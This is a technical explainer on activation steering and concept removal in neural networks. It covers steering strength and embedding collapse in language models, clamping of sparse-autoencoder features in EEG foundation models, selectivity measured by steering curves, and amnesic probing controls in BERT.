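| Strength α | Cosine between the embeddings | Size of the original part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
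| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

At α = 10, the two embeddings point in almost the same direction, and the difference between them is a tenth of its original size. If the embeddings have length r instead of 1, the cosine is α²/(α² + r²), so an α that is harmless for long embeddings can overwhelm short ones. Projection avoids this collapse because it subtracts only as much of v as the embedding contains.

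AUROC can stay high even when the embedding is damaged, because it measures only ranking. At α = 10, a probe that reads along h₁ gives the normalised embeddings scores of 0.10 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, and still ranks them correctly. But the smaller difference matters to the later layers, which learned to respond to differences of the usual size and add contributions that don't shrink in proportion. A better warning sign is the average cosine between the normalised embeddings of unrelated inputs. If it rises towards 1 as the strength increases, the edit is erasing the differences between inputs.

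*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that as the steering strength α grows, the output scores of a transformer, the standard language model architecture, approach those produced by normalising the steering vector v and applying the final output step to it. In this limit, the prompt has no effect. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "geometric" for mathematics. Subtraction has the same limit with −v in place of v, so a strong enough suppression makes the model write whatever −v represents, regardless of the prompt.

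The paper also analyses weak edits, using a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. It measures damage by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. (Tokens are words or fragments of words.) A perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible cross-entropy, so a small move in either direction makes it worse, and the increase starts quadratically:

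ΔCE ≈ ½Vα².

V is the variance, across possible next tokens in a given context, of how strongly each token is associated with the concept, averaged over contexts. It is zero only if the concept doesn't affect the relative likelihood of the next tokens, so steering along a useful direction always does some damage. But halving the strength of a weak edit cuts the damage to a quarter. In eleven language models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U shape near zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths in both directions, as the theory predicts.

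In the simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the steering strength α increases. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is gaining probability and the output hasn't yet collapsed onto a few tokens. The position of the peak depends on the context, so a fixed strength may be too weak for one input and too strong for another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* proposes this kind of variation as one reason steering vectors are unreliable.

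### Direction and length

Adding or subtracting a vector changes both the direction and the length of an embedding. To find out which matters, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, set the two separately. With v as the concept direction, their edit replaces an embedding of length r with

y = βr(γv + √(1 − γ²) p),

where p is the unit direction of everything in the embedding that is perpendicular to v. The number γ sets the cosine between the new embedding and the concept direction, and β sets the new length as a multiple of the old one.

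In seven language models and on four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, probes trained on embeddings scaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes trained on the originals. Probes given only the length did little better than guessing. An embedding's direction therefore carries most of the information about these concepts, and normalising does little harm to them by itself. The shared direction causes the collapse described above.

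The length still affected how well the models worked. At γ = 0.7, the strongest setting, increasing the length by 20% lowered perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) by a factor of about 1.8 compared with the original length. The scores for the target concepts changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. For two perpendicular embeddings like those in the table, γ = 0.7 corresponds to a strength of about 1 and a cosine of 0.49, so models can evidently perform worse long before their embeddings become nearly identical.

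Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that at a fixed length, a strong concept leaves too little room for everything else the embedding must represent, and that a longer embedding restores some of that room. This explanation may be wrong, because multiplying by β enlarges the concept and the rest equally, and in most of these models the next layer normalises the embedding before using it, which removes the common factor. The benefit might instead come from the edited embedding's greater weight relative to what later layers add to it.

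Preserving an embedding's length is not a reliable safeguard. Adding a fixed vector and then restoring the original length gave very similar results to plain addition. Rotating every embedding through the same angle, which also preserves length, gave much higher perplexity at large strengths. These experiments all strengthened a concept at a single layer, three quarters of the way through each model, so the best length for suppression could be different.

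### Excessive breadth

An edit can also destroy information by changing too many features, even if it sets each one to an ordinary value. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues suppress a concept by clamping SAE features to their averages over a reference group, such as the normal recordings. They rank the features by how closely their directions align with the concept direction, clamp the top fraction f, and increase f from 0 to 1.

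At f = 1, every feature of every recording has the average value. If c is the list of these averages, the decoder computes

â* = W_dec c + b_dec,

which no longer depends on the recording. All recordings now have the same embedding, so any probe gives them all the same score and every AUROC is 0.5. This happens whichever concept we choose as the target and however well the SAE separates the features. A fall to 0.5 at full clamping is therefore a property of the procedure and reveals nothing about the network.

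Suppose we use the younger two of the four patients as the reference group. Clamping only the age feature to 1.4 is a selective edit that makes all four patients young without changing illness. If we also clamp the illness feature, we set it to 1, the average of the healthy and the ill young patient. The embedding then collapses, because all four patients decode to the same point, (0.84, 1.12, 1), halfway between healthy and ill.

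The collapse is complete only because this procedure discards the SAE's reconstruction error. If we added each recording's error back, the embeddings would still differ from one another.

Between these extremes, the damage depends on how many features carry the off-target concept. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and its score depends on many features, each contributing the same amount of signal and independent noise. Clamping a random half of them removes both their signal and their noise, and in this model AUROC falls only to 0.89. Clamping 90% lowers it to 0.71. A concept spread over many features can therefore remain detectable until most of them are clamped, while one that depends on a single feature is lost as soon as the edit reaches that feature.

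Projection can be too broad in the same way. Removing k perpendicular directions from an embedding of n numbers removes, on average, k/n of the squared length of a randomly chosen concept direction. For an embedding of 128 numbers, projecting out 20 directions removes about 16% of that squared length, and projecting out all 128 leaves nothing. This matters most for concepts that fill several dimensions, such as the weekday.

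Comparing the distances between embeddings helps to distinguish an edit that is too broad from one that is too strong. Clamping many features shrinks the distances at the edited layer. Subtracting a fixed vector leaves those distances unchanged, so a collapse appears only after a later normalisation. If the suppressed concept is entangled with just one other, neither effect is large, and concepts unrelated to both should remain readable.

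### Embeddings that no input produces

Later layers are trained on the embeddings that real inputs produce. These embeddings fill only part of the embedding space, and an edit can move an embedding out of that part. Researchers often call that part a manifold and such edits "off-manifold".

Suppressing a concept can activate a unit in the next layer that was always off during training. Suppose a unit takes the age reading a and computes ReLU(−a − 1). Readings for real patients range from 1.4 to 6.4, so the unit always outputs zero for them. It therefore has no effect on the result during training, and training doesn't fit the weights that connect it to the rest of the network. Subtracting 5v from the embedding of a younger patient with a reading of 1.4 lowers the reading to −3.6, and the unit outputs 2.6. The untrained weights pass this value on, which may change any concept, including those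 whose directions are perpendicular to v.

Suppressing a concept can damage an embedding even when each number stays within its usual range. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, and the average of seven evenly spaced points on a circle is its centre. If we suppress the weekday by clamping both coordinates to their averages, each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the combination doesn't correspond to any day. The centre may be a better choice than a random point far outside the circle, but later layers have still rarely received it during training.

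An edit may therefore do damage even if it affects only one well-separated feature. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues warn that a feature can respond to a single concept in the data and still trigger a collapse when clamped. Observing when a feature is active shows which inputs it responds to, but not how the network behaves when the feature takes a value that doesn't fit those of the other features.

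Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tried to measure this effect in language models. For each question, they prepared one answer that expresses a concept and a matching answer that expresses its opposite. If the model assigns them probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊/P₋)  and  utility = log((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)).

Preference measures how much more probable one answer is than the other, and utility measures how probable the two answers are together. For instance, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 give a preference of 1.1 and a utility of −0.4. If strong steering changes them to 0.03 and 0.001, preference rises to 3.4 but utility falls to −3.4. The first answer is now 30 times as probable as the second, up from three times, but the model is only a tenth as likely to give it as before.

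In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell on both sides and eventually levelled off too. The curves had similar shapes when Xu and colleagues changed the models' weights instead of adding a vector. They explain the loss of utility by assuming that later layers decode an embedding less reliably the further it is from the natural region.

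Their curves fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The fitted formula uses edit strength as a proxy for distance from the region, and the collapse after normalisation also worsens with strength before levelling off. The utility measure is rather strict, because a sensible answer that differs from both prepared ones counts as a loss.

A more direct test would vary the distance from the natural region while keeping the strength constant. The weekday experiment by Gupta and colleagues came close to this, since moving off the circle changed the output far more than moving the same distance along it. If distance from the region is what matters, two edits of equal strength can do very different amounts of damage, which is why some erasure methods restrict their edits to the natural region.

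## How do steering curves separate selective removal from general damage?

A steering curve plots a probe's score against the extent of an edit. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues clamp a growing share of an SAE's features and record two probe scores at each step, one for the target concept and one for an off-target concept. A selective edit lowers the target's curve early while the off-target curve stays high, whereas general damage lowers both curves together. One pair of scores can't show whether an edit was selective. If both scores are high, the edit may have been too weak, and if both are low, a weaker edit might have spared the off-target concept.

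### The recordings and the networks

The study used electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The 3,036 participants included children and adults, and the recordings lasted 34 minutes on average. About 30% of the recordings were abnormal. Of these, 76% contained epileptiform discharges, the brief, sharp waves typical of epilepsy.

The researchers examined three networks that had already learned from large collections of unlabelled recordings:

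| Network | Layers | Numbers per embedding | Pretraining data | AUROC for abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 3 | 128 | 585,000 hours of sleep recordings | 0.954 |
| REVE | 22 | 512 | 60,000 hours of EEG | 0.944 |
| LaBraM | 12 | 200 | 2,500 hours of EEG | 0.939 |

SleepFM learned to match signals from the same night, such as brain activity and heartbeat. REVE learned to fill in hidden stretches of EEG, and LaBraM learned to predict their frequency content. The researchers then trained every layer of all three networks further to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. The last column gives the AUROC after this fine-tuning.

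For each layer, the researchers trained SAEs with dictionaries from 1 to 64 times as long as the embedding. They looked for the size at which the share of features tied to a single concept most exceeded the share of dead features, which carry no information about the concepts. A dictionary eight times as long as the embedding was best by this measure at 15 of REVE's 22 layers and two of SleepFM's three, but at only three of LaBraM's twelve.

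The clamping procedure discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. To measure the effect of this loss, the researchers replaced each layer's embeddings with their reconstructions, which lowered the AUROC for abnormality by at most 0.017 at any layer of any network. They report this check only for abnormality, so the SAEs could have lost more of the information about the other four concepts (age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication).

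### The clamping procedure

As in the previous section, the researchers clamp the top fraction f of the features to their averages over a reference group and increase f from 0 to 1. They rank the features by |v·wᵢ|, where v is the concept direction from a linear probe and wᵢ is the direction of feature i. At each value of f, they score the decoded embeddings with two further probes, one for the target concept and one for the off-target concept. They train these two probes before clamping anything and then keep them fixed, so the curves don't show whether a newly trained probe could still find the concept.

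The ranking uses the absolute value because a feature that points away from abnormality is as informative about it as one that points towards it. Clamping a feature from its score z to the average c changes the reading along v by (c − z)(v·wᵢ), so the effect depends on the score as well as the alignment. Clamping a feature with an alignment of 0.9 has no effect if its score is already average, while clamping one with an alignment of 0.3 and a score 5 above average lowers the reading by 1.5. The ranking doesn't account for the score, or for how closely a feature aligns with the off-target concept.

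Clamping a feature to its average can also switch it on in embeddings where it was inactive. In a SleepFM dictionary of 1,024 features, only 64 are active at a time, so a typical feature is active in one embedding out of 16. If its score is 4 when active, its average across all embeddings is 0.25. Clamping lowers the score from 4 to 0.25 in one embedding and raises it from 0 to 0.25 in the other 15. At large values of f, hundreds of features are weakly active at once, a combination that the SAE never produces. This may contribute to the general damage at the right-hand end of the curves.

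### The area between the curves

To turn the two curves into a single number, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues calculate the area between them:

Δ = ∫₀¹ (AUROC_off-target(f) − AUROC_target(f)) df.

The following invented scores show how this works. The target curve is the same in both cases, and only the off-target curve differs:

| Fraction of features clamped | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
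| Target concept | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Off-target concept, selective edit | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Off-target concept, wrecking-ball edit | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the selective edit, the gaps between the curves are 0, 0.28, 0.30, 0.15 and 0. Connecting the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 × (0.28 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.1825. For the wrecking-ball edit, the only gap is 0.02 at f = 0.25, which gives an area of 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. The largest possible area here is 0.40, which would require the target to vanish immediately and the off-target concept to stay at 0.90 until f = 1. The gap closes at f = 1 because every recording then has the same embedding.

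The area alone can mislead when the probes start at different levels. Suppose the target starts at 0.75 and the off-target concept at 0.95, and clamping features in random order lowers both in a straight line to 0.50. The gap starts at 0.20 and shrinks steadily to zero, which gives an area of 0.10 even though the edit ignores the concepts entirely. The researchers therefore subtract the average area over random orders π of the features:

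Δ̃ = Δ(ranked) − E[Δ(π)].

They call the result excess selectivity. A positive value means clamping in ranked order removes the target faster, relative to the off-target concept, than clamping in random order does. If random orders gave an average area of 0.005 in the table's example, the selective edit would have an excess selectivity of 0.1775 and the wrecking-ball edit would have zero.

### Results by network and concept

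The test covers 185 combinations of layer and concept, using five concepts and the 37 layers of the three networks. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues sort these combinations into three regimes. A concept is selectively steerable at a layer if its probe has a high AUROC before clamping and its excess selectivity is high. It is encoded but entangled if the AUROC is high but the excess selectivity is close to zero. It is weakly encoded, or "non-encoded", if the AUROC is below 0.7 before clamping, because there is little to remove.

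These are the cases they single out in the version of 15 May 2026:

| Target concept | Network and layer | Off-target concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality | SleepFM, layers 2 and 3 | Age | Selectively steerable |
| Age | SleepFM, layers 2 and 3 | Abnormality | Selectively steerable |
| Anti-seizure medication | LaBraM, layer 12 | Abnormality | Selectively steerable |
| Abnormality | REVE, all representative layers | Age | Encoded but not steerable |
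| Psychiatric medication | SleepFM, layer 1 | Abnormality | Wrecking ball |
| Age | LaBraM, layer 4 | Abnormality | Wrecking ball |
| Sex | All three networks | Abnormality | Weakly encoded |

PulseAugur, an automated index of new research, lists a third version of the paper, with an additional author, in its entry *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal EEG Foundation Model Interpretability*.

Selectivity depends on the network as well as the concept. All three networks detect abnormality about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.95, but the procedure could remove this concept selectively from SleepFM and not from REVE. A doctor could not predict this difference from the networks' accuracy alone.

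The result for anti-seizure medication is surprising. People usually take these drugs because they have seizures, so one would expect medication and abnormality to be heavily entangled. The drugs may have their own effect on the EEG, which the network stores separately. Or the last layer of a network trained to detect abnormality may store abnormality in so many features that almost no edit removes it. The curve for abnormality would stay high in both cases.

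Sex serves as an implicit negative control. Its probe performs poorly even before steering, so its curve should be almost flat, and a high excess selectivity would have suggested a fault in the method. The reason sex is so hard to read is less clear. The researchers measured the starting AUROC on the SAE's reconstructions, so the network may have encoded sex in a form that the SAE lost. Fine-tuning on abnormality may also have weakened the network's encoding of sex.

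The boundary between the regimes is partly a matter of judgment, because the researchers give a cut-off for weak encoding but not for high excess selectivity. With 185 combinations, some will also look selective by chance. The cases where they show the full curves are more convincing than those where they report only the score.

### Age and abnormality

According to Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, clinical concepts such as age and pathology can be so entangled that suppressing either one corrupts the other. Some entanglement between age and pathology makes physiological sense. Slow brain waves are normal in young children but can be a sign of disease in an awake adult, so a network needs to take age into account to interpret them.

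But in the same study, the procedure could remove either concept from SleepFM and spare the other, so the entanglement isn't inevitable. "Impossible" therefore applies at most to particular layers of particular networks. If a hospital wanted to test whether LaBraM's diagnoses depend on age, it could look for a layer where one concept can be removed without damaging the other, or use a different network.

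Even at the fourth layer of LaBraM, the result shows only that this ranking failed. Suppose feature A has an alignment of 0.8 with age and 0.6 with abnormality, while feature B has an alignment of 0.7 with age and none with abnormality. The procedure clamps A first because it ranks features only by their alignment with age. If the two features are equally active, clamping B first would remove almost as much of the age reading without affecting abnormality. A ranking that penalised alignment with the off-target concept might therefore make removal selective in some of the entangled cases.

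Some of the apparent entanglement may also come from the data, if older participants had more abnormal recordings. The published procedure doesn't include training the probes on an age-balanced sample, so the curves can't distinguish a correlation in the data from shared directions in the network.

### What the clamped embeddings correspond to in the EEG

A doctor can't tell from a fall in a probe's score what has changed in terms of brain waves. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues therefore trained a spectral decoder, a small network that takes the embedding of one second of EEG and predicts which frequencies the signal contained. An EEG signal is a sum of waves at different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in its cycle at a given moment). The decoder predicts both for 64 frequency bands between 0 and 64 Hz.

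It recovered the amplitudes well, explaining 82% of their variance for SleepFM, 78% for REVE and 77% for LaBraM. It could hardly recover the phases. The similarity between the predicted and true phases was at most 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers applied the decoder to a recording from an adult with an abnormal EEG, using the second layer of SleepFM and a dictionary of 1,024 features. The decoded spectrum initially had too much power in the slow delta and theta bands and a weak alpha peak at around 10 Hz. The researchers then clamped features to their averages over the normal recordings. With 104 features clamped, about 10% of the dictionary, the spectrum moved towards normal. With 164 clamped, or 16%, it matched the normal reference at every frequency from 0.5 to 45 Hz.

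Clamping these features reduces slow waves and restores the alpha peak in the decoded spectrum, as removing abnormality should. This helps confirm that the concept direction for abnormality relates to the signs neurologists look for. The researchers call the result "physical proof" of targeted manipulation, which seems too strong. The spectrum is the decoder's estimate of what an edited embedding represents, and the decoder was trained on embeddings of real recordings. As explained in the previous section, an edit can produce an embedding that no input produces, and the decoder's output may then be unreliable.

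The match is also almost too close for a selective edit. The reference band in this example is a 95% confidence interval for the normal group's average, which is much narrower than the spread of healthy individuals. With 100 people, for example, the standard error of the average is a tenth of the standard deviation between people. A typical healthy person's spectrum would therefore lie outside the band at many frequencies. A selective edit should produce a healthy version of the same patient, with their own alpha frequency and other personal traits. An edit that makes the spectrum average everywhere may have removed those traits as well. Decoding the spectrum after clamping 164 random features would show how much of the change comes from the ranking.

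The decoder's failure on phase matters because phase helps determine the shape of a wave. A sharp spike and a stretch of noise can have the same amplitudes at every frequency and differ only in phase. Most abnormal recordings in the study contained epileptiform discharges, which neurologists recognise by their shape. The decoded spectrum can therefore look normal even if the embedding still contains signs of epilepsy. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge that they can steer broad frequency patterns but can't generate exact waveforms.

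They explain the failure by saying that pretraining makes the networks discard precise timing, but this may be only part of the answer. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared real EEG with copies that had the same amplitudes but random phases, and found that the embeddings of REVE and LaBraM clearly distinguished the two. The results are compatible because starting a one-second window slightly later changes the phase of every frequency but not the shape of a spike inside the window. The shape depends on how the phases relate to one another, so a network can represent it without representing any single phase. A decoder trained to predict wave shapes, or at least to recognise spikes, might succeed where this one failed.

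In the same study, LaBraM's seizure predictions responded to the test perturbations almost as strongly as to noise. A network can be sensitive to a signal's frequency content without detecting the clinically important waveforms, so a change in the decoded spectrum alone does not show that an edit removed the medically relevant part of a concept.

### Why different edits can have a score near zero

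Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues use "wrecking ball" both for an edit that collapses the whole embedding space and for one whose excess selectivity is close to zero, meaning it is no more selective than clamping features at random. Edits that collapse the space usually have low excess selectivity, but so can edits that don't collapse it.

The area between the two probes' curves can be the same for no damage and maximum damage, even though the curves look different. If both probes start at 0.90 and an edit does nothing until f is almost 1, perhaps because the top-ranked features are rarely active, both curves stay at 0.90 until then and the area between them is zero. The area is also zero if an edit immediately lowers both curves to 0.50.

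The curves can't always distinguish selective removal from general damage. If both fall to 0.50 while f is still small, the edit may have destroyed everything in the embedding and left the network useless. Alternatively, the target may share its features with only the off-target concept, and the network may still work well for purposes that don't depend on either one. A probe for an unrelated third concept would distinguish these cases, because its score would fall only if the damage were general. The study had labels for five concepts, so several off-target curves could have been plotted for each target. With only one, a high score can also be misleading, because the edit may preserve abnormality and destroy everything else.

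The score can also undervalue the most useful edits, because the area is larger when the gap persists over a wide range of f, but a user needs only one good value of f. For example, if a concept depends on very few features, the target score might fall from 0.90 to 0.50 by f = 0.05, while the off-target score stays at 0.90 until f = 0.10 and then falls to 0.50 by f = 0.15. With straight lines between these points, the area is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04, less than a quarter of the 0.1825 in the earlier example. Yet clamping between 5% and 10% of the features hides the target completely and leaves the off-target score at 0.90. In the earlier example, the off-target score had already dropped from 0.90 to 0.80 at f = 0.5, the first point in the table where the target was at 0.50.

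It may be more informative in practice to report how far the off-target score has fallen when the target score first reaches a fixed level, such as 0.55. This also avoids giving weight to the right-hand end of the curves, where the clamp overwrites most of the dictionary and damage is inevitable.

### How the random baseline can mislead

Subtracting the area for random orders is meant to correct for probes that start at different levels, but the correction is imperfect. In the earlier example, the target starts at 0.75, the off-target concept starts at 0.95, and the area between their curves is 0.10 under random clamping. If the ranked features do almost nothing until the end, both curves stay flat and the area is close to 0.20. The excess selectivity is about 0.10, so an edit that removes almost nothing until the end appears selective. If the ranked features damage both concepts twice as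 fast as random ones, both curves reach 0.50 at f = 0.5 and the area is 0.05. The excess selectivity is −0.05, even though the edit is no less selective than the random one.

Random curves probably fall later than these straight lines when the concepts are spread over many features. This brings the random area closer to 0.20, which reduces the false positive but makes the false negative worse. The problem is likely to arise in practice because abnormality is the off-target concept for four of the five targets, and the networks detect it very well.

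The problem arises because the ranked and random edits clamp the same number of features but don't necessarily move the embedding the same distance. Other work on EEG networks suggests that such differences can be large. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) removed the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) from the input signal and measured the change in how often SAE features were active. As a control, they removed an equally wide band (30 to 34 Hz). They did both for 27 combinations of network, dataset and depth, including nine with REVE.

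Removing alpha changed the SAE features 7.33 times as much as the control did on average, but most, though not all, of this apparent preference for alpha waves came from the size of the edit. EEG contains much more power at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the signal more than the control did. When Cao and colleagues blended the larger edit with the original signal until both edits had the same size, the average ratio dropped to 1.42, and in eight of the 27 combinations the ratio was no longer above 1. For REVE, the average was 1.81, and the ratio stayed above 1 in all nine combinations.

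Cao and colleagues edited the input, not the embedding, so their numbers don't apply to the steering curves, but the remedy does. One could plot the probe scores against the distance the embedding has moved, instead of the number of clamped features, and compare ranked and random orders at equal distances. A ranking then couldn't score better or worse just because its features were more or less active than average.

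### Which recordings the clamp changes

The meaning of the steering curves also depends on whether the researchers clamp all the recordings or only some. Their formula applies to "a source sample", which suggests that when they steer from abnormal to normal, they clamp only the abnormal recordings. But they don't say whether they also clamp the normal ones before calculating AUROC.

Clamping every recording gives them all the same embedding at f = 1, so both probes must end at 0.50. Clamping only the abnormal recordings preserves the differences among the normal ones. The abnormality probe still ends near 0.50, because every abnormal recording now gets the normal group's average score, and roughly half of the normal recordings score below that average. The age probe doesn't have to fall nearly as far.

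An invented example shows the size of the difference. Suppose 30% of the recordings are abnormal in each of two equally large age groups, the probe for age has an AUROC of 0.90, and its scores follow a bell curve in each group. At f = 1, a randomly chosen older and a randomly chosen younger participant fall into one of these cases:

| Pair | Probability | Chance of a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
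| Both normal | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| One normal, one abnormal | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Both abnormal | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The AUROC for age is therefore 0.49 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.82 + 0.09 × 0.50, or about 0.83. The edit has destroyed all age information in the abnormal recordings, but the curve looks as if the edit had preserved it. Random orders end at the same point, so the subtraction removes part of this advantage from the excess selectivity, though it doesn't make the curve itself easier to interpret.

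Clamping only one group can also distort the off-target score in the other direction. If most abnormal recordings come from older participants, moving only those recordings' embeddings shifts the older group relative to the younger one. This can change the ranking by age even if every clamped embedding moves by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them.

It is similarly unclear what f is a fraction of. At one point, the researchers describe ranking only the features that respond to the concept more than chance would explain, but their formula defines f as a fraction of the whole dictionary. If they ranked only the responsive features, f = 1 would leave many others unclamped, and the curves could end well above 0.50. To make such curves comparable between studies, researchers would need to report which features they clamp and in which recordings.

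### The effect of fine-tuning on abnormality

All three networks had been fine-tuned to detect abnormality, which affects every row of the results. When abnormality is the off-target concept, the test measures whether an edit spares the concept the network was trained to detect. Fine-tuning may have spread abnormality over many features, which would make it robust and make edits to other concepts look more selective than they are. The same edits could do far more damage to a weakly represented off-target concept.

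The same robustness could make abnormality hard to remove when it is the target, which may be what happened in REVE. If abnormality is present in hundreds of features, clamping the best-aligned ones first removes it hardly any faster than clamping random ones, and the excess selectivity is close to zero. The concept would then be redundant, and "encoded but not steerable" would be an accurate description, while "wrecking ball" would not. Testing this explanation requires checking whether REVE's curve for abnormality stays high or falls together with the curve for age.

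Fine-tuning could also have created entanglement. If age helps predict abnormality in the training data, a network can improve its predictions by combining the two in the same features. The results therefore describe three networks fine-tuned for a particular diagnosis, and their original versions may behave differently.

It should be possible to repeat the test without fine-tuning, at least for newer networks. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* reports that SleepFM-2, the successor to SleepFM, detected pathology in a BrainCapture dataset with an AUROC of 0.945, using a linear probe on the fixed network. This is close to the 0.954 of the fine-tuned SleepFM, which also used recordings from a BrainCapture device, though the two results may not be directly comparable. If abnormality can be detected this well without fine-tuning, steering curves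 from the fixed network would show how much of the selectivity and entanglement comes from the original training.

### From probe scores to the network's diagnosis

Steering curves measure what a probe can recover from the edited embedding, not how the rest of the network uses it. For the doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on age, the edit's effect on the diagnosis matters more.

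*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) shows that selective removal and general damage can differ. The researchers tested LaBraM and two other EEG networks on five medical tasks, using 63 standard EEG measurements, such as the power in a frequency band. For each measurement, they removed the embedding directions that predict it, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how much the network's task performance fell.

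Of 945 combinations of network, task and measurement, 847 passed the test for whether the embedding encodes the measurement. In 648 of these, removing the measurement from the embedding reliably lowered the network's performance, and by more than removing random directions did. In the other 199, nearly a quarter of the 847, the researchers could not confirm that the network used the measurement. These measurements describe the signal, not the patient, so the proportions may be different for age or medication.

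Because the steering curve for age in SleepFM is selective, a doctor can put the edited embedding back into the network and see whether the diagnosis changes, with some confidence that the edit has left the signs of disease in place. The same experiment in the fourth layer of LaBraM would be hard to interpret, because a changed diagnosis could come from losing information about age or about abnormality.

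## Which other measures and controls show that a removal is selective?

Steering curves compare two probe scores. Language model researchers have tested selectivity in other ways, some of which measure the network's own output. Each of these tests needs a comparison, such as the damage from a random edit, and a poor choice can reverse the result.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, uses grammatical information such as the missing word's part of speech. They removed this information from BERT's final embeddings and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

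To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, projected out the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. When the property was part of speech, which had twelve categories, each round removed up to twelve directions, and the whole removal took out 240. An edit this large could harm the model whatever it removed, so for comparison they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the model the true part of speech alongside the edited embedding and retrained the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the part of speech is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the edit also removed something else.

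These are some of their results for word prediction:

| Property removed | Directions | Original accuracy | After removal | After random removal | With the label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 675 | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 59.5% |
| Syntactic role | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 20.5% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 95 | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% | 60.4% |
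| Start of a phrase | 35 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

Removing information about the twelve parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 percentage points, compared with 2 for removing random directions, so BERT does seem to use this information. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 86% accuracy, but removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one point, so BERT hardly uses it in its last step.

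The removal of syntactic role fails this test. BERT's embeddings have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 random directions erases them entirely, and the targeted removal did just as badly. Adding the syntactic role back raised accuracy to only 20.5%, so the edit must have removed a lot of other information.

In the control that gives the label back, accuracy can return to its original level even if some damage remains, because the label would also help an undamaged model. For part of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%, because knowing that the missing word is a pronoun, for example, makes it easier to predict. A fairer benchmark would be an undamaged model that receives the same label and the same retraining.

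### How large the random edit should be

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. They compared the repeated projection with mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average embedding and the average of all the others. They also measured the cosine between each embedding before and after the edit:

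| Method and property | Directions | Cosine, targeted | Cosine, random | Accuracy, targeted | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection, syntactic role | 738 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 17.0% | 9.2% |
| Repeated projection, 45 parts of speech | 900 | 0.47 | −0.03 | 13.9% | 4.7% |
| Repeated projection, 12 parts of speech | 240 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 33.3% | 54.3% |
| Mean projection, syntactic role | 41 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
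| Mean projection, 45 parts of speech | 45 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 34.2% | 56.7% |
| Mean projection, 12 parts of speech | 12 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 48.6% | 56.9% |

In the first two rows, random directions did more damage than the targeted ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that repeated projection can't establish whether the model uses these properties. They are probably right that the method is too destructive, but the comparison is also unfair because the random edits removed more of the embedding. For a projection, the cosine between h and h′ equals |h′|/|h|, so its square is the share of the squared length that survives. The targeted edit for syntactic role preserved about 0.50² = 25% of the squared length, and the random edit about 0.19² = 4%. Many of the 738 targeted directions evidently overlapped, since the number of independent dimensions in the data fell by only 425, whereas random directions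 hardly ever overlap completely. In the second row, 900 random directions in a 768-dimensional space must remove everything.

Mean projection has the opposite mismatch. Removing the 41 targeted directions for syntactic role took away about 34% of the squared length, while removing 41 random ones took away about 6%. Targeted directions follow the differences between real embeddings, so they usually carry more of the length than random directions. A random edit with the same number of directions is then too weak a control, and almost any targeted edit looks important next to it.

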